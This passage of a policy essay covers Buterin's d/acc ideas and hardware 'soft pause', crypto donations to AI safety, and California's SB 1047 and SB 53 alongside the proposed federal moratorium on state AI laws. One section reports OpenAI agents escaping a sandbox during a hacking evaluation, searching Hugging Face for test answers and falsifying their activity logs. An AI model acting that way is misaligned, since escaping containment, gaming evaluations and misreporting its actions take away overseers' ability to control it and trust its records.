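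Requiring all three signatures lets any one body halt the machines. Suppose that each body has a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger, and a 2 percent chance each year of halting the machines without good reason. If they judge independently, all three miss the danger only 2.7 percent of the time, but the chance of a needless shutdown is nearly 6 percent a year. If two signatures were enough, the chance of a needless shutdown would fall to about 0.1 percent a year, but the chance of missing a danger would rise to about 22 percent. Buterin's version accepts more needless shutdowns to reduce the chance of missing a real danger, which makes sense if the danger is extinction.

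Buterin's scheme controls only hardware that contains the special chip, so it can't cut computing power by 90 percent until such hardware provides at least 90 percent of the total. He doesn't resolve this practical difficulty. Governments would have to agree on the scheme, manufacturers would have to redesign their products, and data centres would have to replace older machines. If superintelligence is a few years away, these changes might not be finished in time.

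Buterin describes both liability and the soft pause as "temporary stopgaps". He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so a pause is useful only if people use it to build defences.

In July 2025 Buterin also questioned how fast the danger would arrive, in a response to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI leads by 2030 to something like utopia or to annihilation. He objected that the scenario gives the attacking AI extraordinary powers while the rest of the world's defences stay much as they are. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay to add his own comments. Buterin's objection is good if defenders can buy AI nearly as strong as the attacker's. It is weaker if the best system stays inside one company, and weaker still if defenders must install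 filters in millions of buildings while the attacker needs only a laboratory.

### Is a soft pause still decentralist?

The proposal is not decentralist in one sense, since any one of three organisations could shut down nearly all the world's AI. A decentralist could add that an official who controls an off switch can ask for favours in return for not using it.

But the three bodies would have only one power, so they couldn't choose who builds AI, read anyone's data, or license one company and refuse its rival. Ownership of the hardware and use of the models would stay as widely spread as before. Buterin contrasts this with AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin writes that if the world must limit people, it should limit everyone equally.

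The soft pause is perhaps best described as a narrow exception to Buterin's decentralism. Critics reasonably worry that a later government could change the design that treats all owners equally. Once every industrial machine contains a chip that obeys outside signatures, that government could demand a version that gives different orders to different owners.

### How crypto paid for AI safety

Buterin funded AI safety research long before he wrote about d/acc. In 2017 he gave MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, about $764,000 in ether (Ethereum's currency), and in May 2021 he gave it another $4.4 million. An anonymous crypto investor gave MIRI $15.6 million at about the same time.

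Sam Bankman-Fried and others at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the larger FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future, including AI safety, and had committed about $160 million by September. FTX collapsed in November after it emerged that the exchange had misused its customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned, some grantees never received their money, and the bankruptcy estate tried to recover grants already paid. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The collapse was a clear example of the danger decentralists see in trusting one person, although FTX was itself a crypto company.

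The largest gift was almost accidental. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin half of all the coins without asking him, apparently as publicity. The price then soared. Buterin gave some of the coins away, and he says the windfall paid for CryptoRelief and Balvi, two organisations working on Covid-19 and other airborne diseases. Balvi funds only open-source projects.

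Another share went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. FLI raised about $500 million by selling the coins, more than a hundred times what Buterin had given MIRI that spring. In March 2023 it published the best-known call for a pause in AI development, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has also lobbied lawmakers in Europe and the United States. Buterin, one of the world's leading advocates of decentralisation, had therefore helped to build one of the richest groups campaigning for governments to restrict AI.

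### The dispute with the Future of Life Institute

In March 2026 Buterin publicly criticised FLI's political work. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded the institute and runs it, replied.

Buterin and Aguirre have published similar proposals. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argued that governments should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence, and that developers should build powerful tools that stay under human control. He proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train and run a model, along with strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Buterin also favors tools over autonomous agents, and he proposes liability and hardware controls too. The main difference is that Aguirre's limits would always apply, whereas Buterin's proposed pause would be used only in an emergency.

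The two men disagree more about how to achieve AI safety than about what it requires. Buterin wrote in 2023 that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. A wealthy campaign for new laws can look like such a plan even if its aims are good, because the laws give officials power and the campaigners answer mainly to their own board. In his November 2026 essay, he also endorsed Alexander's old argument about "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for people who are right. Careful debate is one, because true claims are easier to support with evidence. Political campaign money is a poor weapon by that standard because it works equally well for anyone who has it.

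FLI also has a strong case. Someone has to persuade governments to adopt liability rules or require special chips in AI hardware, and Buterin doesn't explain in his essays who would do it. AI companies and their investors spend heavily on politics, so if safety advocates stay out, lawmakers will hear mostly from people who profit from fast development. Buterin can reasonably object to how a group campaigns, but his own soft pause would need an international political effort at least as large as anything FLI has attempted.

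Donors also find it hard to control how a gift is used once they have made it. Buterin could have attached conditions or paid the money out over several years, but that would have kept more of the power with him, which fits poorly with his support for decentralization.

### Buterin against Verdon

The same month, Buterin debated Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account. a16z crypto released the debate as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* on 25 March 2026, and a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) brought it to a wider audience on 9 April. Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z's crypto arm, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, hosted the debate. Lazzarin was not neutral about slowing AI development, since he has also recorded an episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*.

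Verdon and Buterin both dislike monopoly but would fight it differently. According to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argued that broad technological acceleration is the best antidote, while Buterin wanted decentralized infrastructure built for defence. They also differed on speed. Coinlive reports that Buterin did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer arriving in eight years than in four. He argued that computing power alone can't speed up the kinds of progress that take account of people's individual circumstances. He called it "extremely imbalanced acceleration" when some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless.

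Whether Verdon's antidote would work depends on how AI improves. Buterin had explained in his interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the leader's proportional advantage stays the same, but if the growth rate rises as systems become more capable, a small lead becomes a large one.

Suppose one company's AI has a capability score of 110 and its rival's has 100. In the first case, both scores double every year. In the second, each score is multiplied every year by its current value divided by 50, so the rival's score still doubles in the first year.

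| Year | Leader's advantage with steady doubling | Leader's advantage with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 21% |
| 2 | 10% | 46% |
| 3 | 10% | 114% |

In the first case Verdon could be right, because rivals stay close however fast everyone goes. In the second, going faster brings the monopoly sooner. Buterin added a worse possibility, in which one developer finds a single great improvement and uses it to find all the others before anyone else can. Hanson and Yudkowsky had earlier disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest, but Verdon and Buterin both come from the camp that fears concentrated power. Hanson had joined Buterin on the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference.

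The debate also covered autonomous agents and artificial life, which Buterin had already argued about with some crypto developers. Early in 2026 a developer known as Sigil announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Some people in crypto admire such "sovereign" AI because no company or state controls it. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, Buterin warned that giving AI more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase the danger. For him, decentralization means that people keep control of their tools, and an AI that nobody controls would violate that principle as much as one controlled by a dictator.

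Buterin's own plans for AI are more modest. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Ethereum-Led Alternative to the ‘Race for AGI’* describes a programme that includes zero-knowledge payments, which would let people pay for an AI service privately, and language models that run on people's own machines.

### Should the careful company win the race?

In November 2026 Buterin turned to a plan popular with some AI safety advocates. Alexander had criticised SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), a strategy under which employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open what he called Plan C, in which companies that care about alignment would build the largest lead they could, pause at the critical point to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. In 2015 he had similarly wanted Dr. Good to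 have enough of a lead to finish testing.

Buterin, who counts Alexander among his heroes, thought Plan C amounted in practice to the cruder demand that America should dominate AI, because in both cases a group that considers itself good races to build a dangerous technology before anyone worse can. He also thought it did badly on a test he had learned partly from Alexander, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his argument that if several companies each believe only they can be trusted with a decisive lead, each will see the others as a threat, and the result is an arms race.

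Alexander's position is milder than this might suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also rejected his argument, but pointed out that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, which Alexander calls Plan A. Plan C is for a world without a pause. Anyone who rejects Plan C has to say what careful developers should do in that world, since resigning wouldn't stop the careless ones.

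According to EconoTimes, Buterin's alternative combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He expressed sympathy for companies in China and elsewhere that release open-weight models, and argued that such models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. But each release also increases the number of people who could misuse the technology. If 10,000 people had it instead of 1,000, defences would have to stop 99 in 100 attempts, rather than nine in ten, to keep the yearly risk at 9.5 percent. Buterin's case for openness therefore depends on building defences at least as fast as the models spread.

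## California's SB 1047 and the claim that it threatened open source

If developers publish strong models, as Buterin would like, lawmakers have to decide who is responsible when someone else modifies one and uses it to do harm. California's legislature tried to settle this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Opponents predicted that it would crush open-source AI, by which they loosely meant open-weight models. The bill changed a lot between its introduction in February and its passage by the legislature in August, and several of the best-known complaints fit the early drafts much better than the final one.

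### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version, one adjusted with further training, counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

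Lawmakers wanted SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They excluded harm from information provided by a model if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere.

The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly, before training began
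- write a safety plan, follow it, and publish it with trade secrets and sensitive details removed
- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep it off the market while an unreasonable risk remained
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

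The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages, which the bill didn't cap.

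### What changed in August

Wiener revised the bill that month partly on Anthropic's advice, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describes two of the changes. Researchers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open covered model would no longer count as its developers. Wiener also replaced a proposed industry oversight agency, the Frontier Model Division, with a board inside an existing agency. The final text gave one of the board's nine seats to a member of the open-source community.

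The 16 April 2024 version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* was stricter than the final bill in other ways. It had no cost threshold, so the amount of computation alone could bring a model under the bill. A developer's safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not enable critical harm, whereas the final bill required "reasonable care". Under that standard, which is familiar from negligence law, a developer must take sensible precautions, and a bad outcome doesn't by itself prove a violation.

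### Who was for and against it

Andreessen Horowitz led the opposition, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders. Google, Microsoft and Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, wrote to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Some opponents had no large AI business to protect. The non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI, along with Hugging Face, complained that the bill's definitions were vague and its computing thresholds would soon be obsolete, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports.

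Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked how universities would train the next generation without access to the proper models (quoted in CalChamber Alert, *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill*, 2024). Several Democrats in Congress also objected. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

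The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode; and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, also supported the bill. One of their main arguments was that leading companies had already promised to test their models for severe dangers, but that these promises weren't enough because companies could drop them under competitive pressure.

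These positions fit poorly with Andreessen's theory that big AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors. Google opposed the bill, and so did OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier. OpenAI told Wiener that safety rules should come from the federal government. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024) describes how two former OpenAI employees pointed out the contrast between the company's earlier request and its opposition to the bill. It also quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who called the companies' resistance "the most classic story in all of politics" and was surprised that reporters found it odd.

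Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill, but only after Wiener accepted several of the company's suggestions. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The changes relaxed the rules for every developer and protected people who fine-tune models cheaply, so it's hard to see how they hurt Anthropic's smaller rivals. Getting lawmakers to rewrite a bill can still be a sign of capture, but the companies' lobbying looks more like the kind of capture that worried most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, in which industry secures weak rules or none.

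### The claim that it banned open models

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, set out the firm's case in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), predicting that legal risk would leave open-source AI research in the United States "completely crushed".

The April version gave him some grounds for this. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it, including all copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person". The drafters didn't make clear whether "a person" meant only the developer or anyone. If it meant anyone, a developer could hardly have published a covered model, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

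A developer could avoid the duty through an exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had altered the model to bring one out. A model weaker than one already known to be harmless would have qualified easily, but the best open model in the world might not have.

In the bill's final version, a full shutdown meant stopping training and any copies "controlled by a developer". Developers could publish covered models unless doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule could have prevented the publication of some very capable models, but it did not ban open release.

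### The claim that it would ruin small developers

Midha said that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance the technology. Whether a small developer faced these risks depended on the thresholds. The table applies both versions to invented cases.

| Developer | April version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up spends $10 million training a model with 10^25 operations | Covered only if the model should match a 2024 model above 10^26 | Not covered |
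| Start-up spends $60 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
| University spends $50,000 fine-tuning a covered model | Original developer has the duties | Original developer has the duties |
| Company spends $20 million fine-tuning a covered model with 4 × 10^25 operations | Original developer has the duties | Company has the duties |
| Company spends $150 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered |

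The performance test in the April version of the bill threatened start-ups. As methods improve, a small developer can match an older and much more expensive model, so the law would have covered smaller developers each year. But Wiener had added the $100 million threshold before Midha spoke in June. Midha replied that nobody knew which costs counted towards it, and asked whether salaries, data and earlier training runs did. The final text counted only the cost of the computation used in training, at market prices.

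A company that had spent $100 million on computation could still have lost a great deal in court, but it wasn't a small developer. The better argument was that the bill could have harmed start-ups and universities that build on other people's models, even if it never applied to them. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models to avoid being sued, these groups would have lost access to those models. Li made this kind of objection, and the amendments only partly answered it.

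### The claim that developers could go to prison

The April version required a senior officer to certify compliance each year "under penalty of perjury". Perjury, which can lead to prison in California, means wilfully stating something material that one knows to be false. An engineer who misjudged a model would not have committed it, nor would a developer whose model a terrorist misused. The April text also protected developers who claimed the exemption by mistake, if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until they complied.

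Under an earlier version of the bill, people could have gone to prison for lying to the state about a dangerous model, but claims that they could be jailed for doing research were exaggerated. The final bill kept the annual statement but removed the reference to perjury, and its penalties were civil.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Open models would have been hard to regulate even if the bill had been perfectly drafted. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or turn the model off. It can do none of this to copies that other people have downloaded. The developer's last effective safety decision is whether to publish the model, and it has to decide before it knows how other people will use it.

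Under the final bill, the shutdown and incident-reporting duties covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, but the duty of reasonable care also covered copies held by others. The bill forbade releasing a model if its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes liability as covering models that developers "directly control". The bill also voided licence terms that shifted liability to users.

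Responsibility passed to someone else only if they did enough fine-tuning to create a new covered model. The clause on smaller changes was badly worded, and a lawyer could have argued that it excluded fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. Under that reading, nobody would have been responsible for the cheapest and most common alterations, which is presumably not what the drafters wanted.

Suppose a developer hires biologists to fine-tune a copy of its new model for a few weeks, and the altered copy gives real help with making a dangerous virus. The developer might reasonably sell access to the original, which refuses such requests, and ban customers who try to get around the refusals. It would struggle to show that publishing the weights was reasonable. SB 1047 could therefore have allowed a company to rent out a model that it couldn't publish. Supporters thought this was right because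 the risks differ, while opponents said it favored closed companies. Both points were correct, and which matters more depends on how much additional harm open weights make possible.

Midha compared the bill to blaming car makers for accidents in cars that drivers have modified. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law pursuing malicious users instead. His comparison leaves out that the bill covered only critical harms to which the model had materially contributed. Punishing users also does little to deter someone like Nielsen's cultist, who doesn't expect to survive the crime.

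Buterin has suggested another principle, what he calls a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they do control what they build, the law can require them to use part of that control for public purposes. Nobody would then have a duty they couldn't perform, but a developer could shed its duties by publishing the model. Buterin thought the difficulty of applying liability to open models was manageable, partly because the most powerful models would probably stay closed.

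### Thresholds that go out of date

Buterin disagreed with people who called SB 1047 a threat to open source. Its cost thresholds limited it to the most powerful models, and he thought even Meta's Llama 3 was probably below those thresholds.

In hindsight, he found a different fault in the bill, which was that training cost had become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Soon after the bill failed, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, then among the best in the world, for about $6 million, or 6 percent of the bill's cost threshold. OpenAI's o1 model had also shifted some of the cost from training to use, because it did more computation on each question.

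The bill's most likely failure was to cover too few dangerous models. Midha had also predicted that the thresholds would quickly become outdated, but he expected them to cover more and more small developers. The cost threshold would have the opposite effect as computing prices fell. If $100 million buys 10^26 operations today and the price halves, a model will need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the threshold, so developers can build ever stronger models without being covered. The state agency couldn't have corrected this by lowering the computing threshold, because a model had to exceed both thresholds.

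### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the amended bill 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too broad, because it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He did not mention Midha's objections about open source, perjury and the ruin of start-ups. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe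 before acting.

Newsom had identified a weakness, as DeepSeek soon demonstrated. But the size threshold also protected small developers. Extending the bill to cheaper models would have put a much greater burden on the start-ups whose investors were celebrating the veto.

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and that outsiders be able to check this. Wiener turned some of its recommendations into SB 53. The new bill omitted SB 1047's liability provisions, shutdown rule and checks on cloud customers, all of which critics had attacked (Carnegie Endowment 2025).

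| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
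| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty for a developer | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying the model, so the developer must issue a report when it publishes them but has no duty to control the copies afterwards. This largely removes the conflict with open source.

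The legislature weakened the bill further in its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. They removed outside audits planned for 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that the bill passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

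Anthropic, which had been cautious about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google and OpenAI are not on the committee's list of registered opponents, though they had not necessarily all changed their minds. *The U.S.’s Biggest State by Population and Economy* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who still wanted national rules instead of "a patchwork of state or local regulations".

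The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups softened their position to "oppose unless amended". Their main complaint, nearly the reverse of Midha's, was that the bill exempted small developers. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a risky model, a point the governor's experts had also made. But some of the largest technology companies belong to these groups, and the capture theory predicts that such companies will ask for costly rules to cover their smaller competitors. Lawmakers refused to extend the bill to small developers.

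### The law's first test

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not have to report it to the state.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

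A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents also falsified logs, which the test was not designed to measure. The officials who administer the law still interpret it as not applying.

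Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's reporting requirement probably would have applied, provided the models met its cost threshold. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. The attorney general would still have had to show that the episode demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

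The case for mandatory audits is stronger. Outside researchers could study the attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed to examine just 18 days of activity and not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have given auditors a legal right to the necessary records, although a yearly audit could easily have come too late to prevent the attack.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was the company that had benefited from the gap in the law, which suggests more than the motive a sceptic could see, that of a large company seeking rules that would also bind its rivals.

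*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still considers SB 53 a critical first step because it produces evidence that later laws can use, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The paper is not a detached assessment, since its co-author Cuéllar helped lead the governor's experts and has since joined Anthropic. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

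Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna said it was better to regulate AI at the federal level, where Congress had still passed no comprehensive law.

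## The moratorium on state AI laws and the right to compute

Several libertarian policy groups share Khanna's preference for federal AI rules over state ones, though they want far fewer rules than he does. They have worked for a federal block on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected. They have also worked for "right to compute" laws, which make a government justify restrictions on owning or using computers. Montana enacted the first in April 2025.

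### Permissionless innovation

Both ideas rest on a principle called permissionless innovation, which holds that people should be free to try out new technologies without asking first, and that governments should step in only when there is good evidence of serious harm. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a market-oriented Washington think tank, popularised the phrase with a 2014 book of that name. He says in the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he has argued for a "freedom to innovate" for 34 years, about as long as the cypherpunks have existed.

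The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that most harms blamed on AI are existing offences committed with a new tool. An employer whose hiring software discriminates breaks the same civil rights law as one whose manager does. Laws on fraud, negligence and defective products also already apply to AI. The centre would rather have courts punish harm after it happens than have regulators try to prevent it.

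That approach works for common, fairly small harms, because victims can sue and developers can learn from the verdicts, but it works badly for a catastrophe, for the same reasons as Buterin's liability scheme. The centre leaves existential risk to Congress. That is reasonable in itself, but a block on state laws would take effect at once, and Congress might take years to act.

### The ten-year moratorium

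By 2025 state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI. In 2024 Thierer had proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI rules, and Republicans in Congress put a version of it into the main budget bill of 2025. The House passed the bill in May. The provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions, with exceptions for laws that treat AI like any other technology.

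The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association backed the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it. So did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group founded in 1994 during the fight over the Clipper chip.

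Supporters tried to reassure senators that the pause was narrow. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* said the pause would restrict only laws on the design or training of models and would not affect existing laws. But the House text also covered automated decisions and barred enforcement of existing laws.

Senators discussed a compromise that would cut the moratorium to five years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first supported the moratorium, then turned against it. Her state had recently protected musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she wanted federal laws on children's safety and privacy in place before Congress blocked the states. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. This count understates support for the idea, because even Ted Cruz, who had led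 the effort in the Senate, voted to remove the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed.

### Why opponents of central power turned to Washington

Some of the moratorium's supporters normally distrust central government, yet they were asking it to overrule the fifty states. Their main defence is that America has one market for software, and that each state law adds to the fixed costs that burden start-ups most.

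The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws overlap. Suppose 20 states each pass an AI law, and complying with any one of them costs a company $200,000 a year. If the laws have nothing in common, the company pays $4 million a year. If nine-tenths of the work for one law also satisfies the others, it pays $200,000 for the first and $20,000 for each of the other 19, a total of $580,000.

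Libertarians differ on which case is more realistic. The International Center for Law & Economics expects a national company to follow the strictest rule from each state. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that this approach may not work for privacy laws, because states base them on different frameworks. Marar (2026) quotes her in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* to argue for a national privacy law. Her argument probably also applies to laws on AI in hiring or lending, which reach small firms and can differ in many ways. It is weaker for laws on the most powerful models, because the New York and Illinois laws resemble SB 53, which largely spares small companies.

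Some of the evidence supports a different conclusion from the one people cite it for. Marar cites a 2022 study in which 33 percent fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the EU adopted its data protection law, the GDPR. But the GDPR largely applies a single set of rules across the EU, so fragmentation can't explain much of the fall. If the study is right, burdensome uniform rules can do more damage than a patchwork of lighter ones. The International Center for Law & Economics also cites an estimate that regulation cut innovation by 5.4 percent. That figure comes from research on French labour rules for firms with 50 or more employees, and AI laws may have quite different effects.

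A better argument for a federal law is that it would restore some self-government to states other than California. California's market is so large that companies often apply its rules everywhere, so its legislators can set policy for people in Texas who cannot vote for them.

Libertarians can also argue that rights belong to individuals, not states. A state legislature can censor or seize property just as Congress can, so someone who cares about liberty should welcome protection from either. This position is coherent, but the moratorium didn't follow it, because it would have restrained the states and left the federal government free to restrict AI. A year later, the federal government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

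### The federalist reply

Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who had criticised the Clipper chip in 1993, opposed the moratorium. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argued that the greatest danger from AI today is the power it concentrates in trillion-dollar companies. Congress had done almost nothing about this, so they considered the states "the only effective policy levers we have". They warned that if Congress stopped the states from regulating AI, companies could concentrate their lobbying on Washington, and state representatives would be unable to act for their voters.

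They also think states can act quickly, fit rules to local needs and learn from one another's mistakes. This is close to Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. Critics of the moratorium pointed out that local officials are often the first to hear that a school's facial recognition or a landlord's screening software is hurting people. Sanders and Schneier don't trust the federal government to build AI in the public interest either, and would like states to develop their own public models.

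They are less persuasive when they dismiss the burden of a patchwork of state laws by noting that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation. Federal law generally stops states from setting their own safety standards for cars where a national standard exists, and a federal agency approves new drugs for the whole country. Their comparison with Europe is stronger for large companies, which already comply with EU rules stricter than any state's, but it doesn't show that a ten-person start-up could do the same.

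The moratorium's supporters also make a weak comparison. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a 2004 law that gave private spaceflight companies a "learning period" without new safety rules. That law limited rules meant to protect the people on board, who had agreed to the risk. Companies still needed a federal licence to launch, partly to protect people on the ground. The people an AI catastrophe would hurt are more like those on the ground, because they would not have agreed to the risk.

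### From an executive order to a federal minimum

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, predicted after the Senate vote that the moratorium could return alongside a broader federal framework. The effort to block state laws returned first without that framework, in an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

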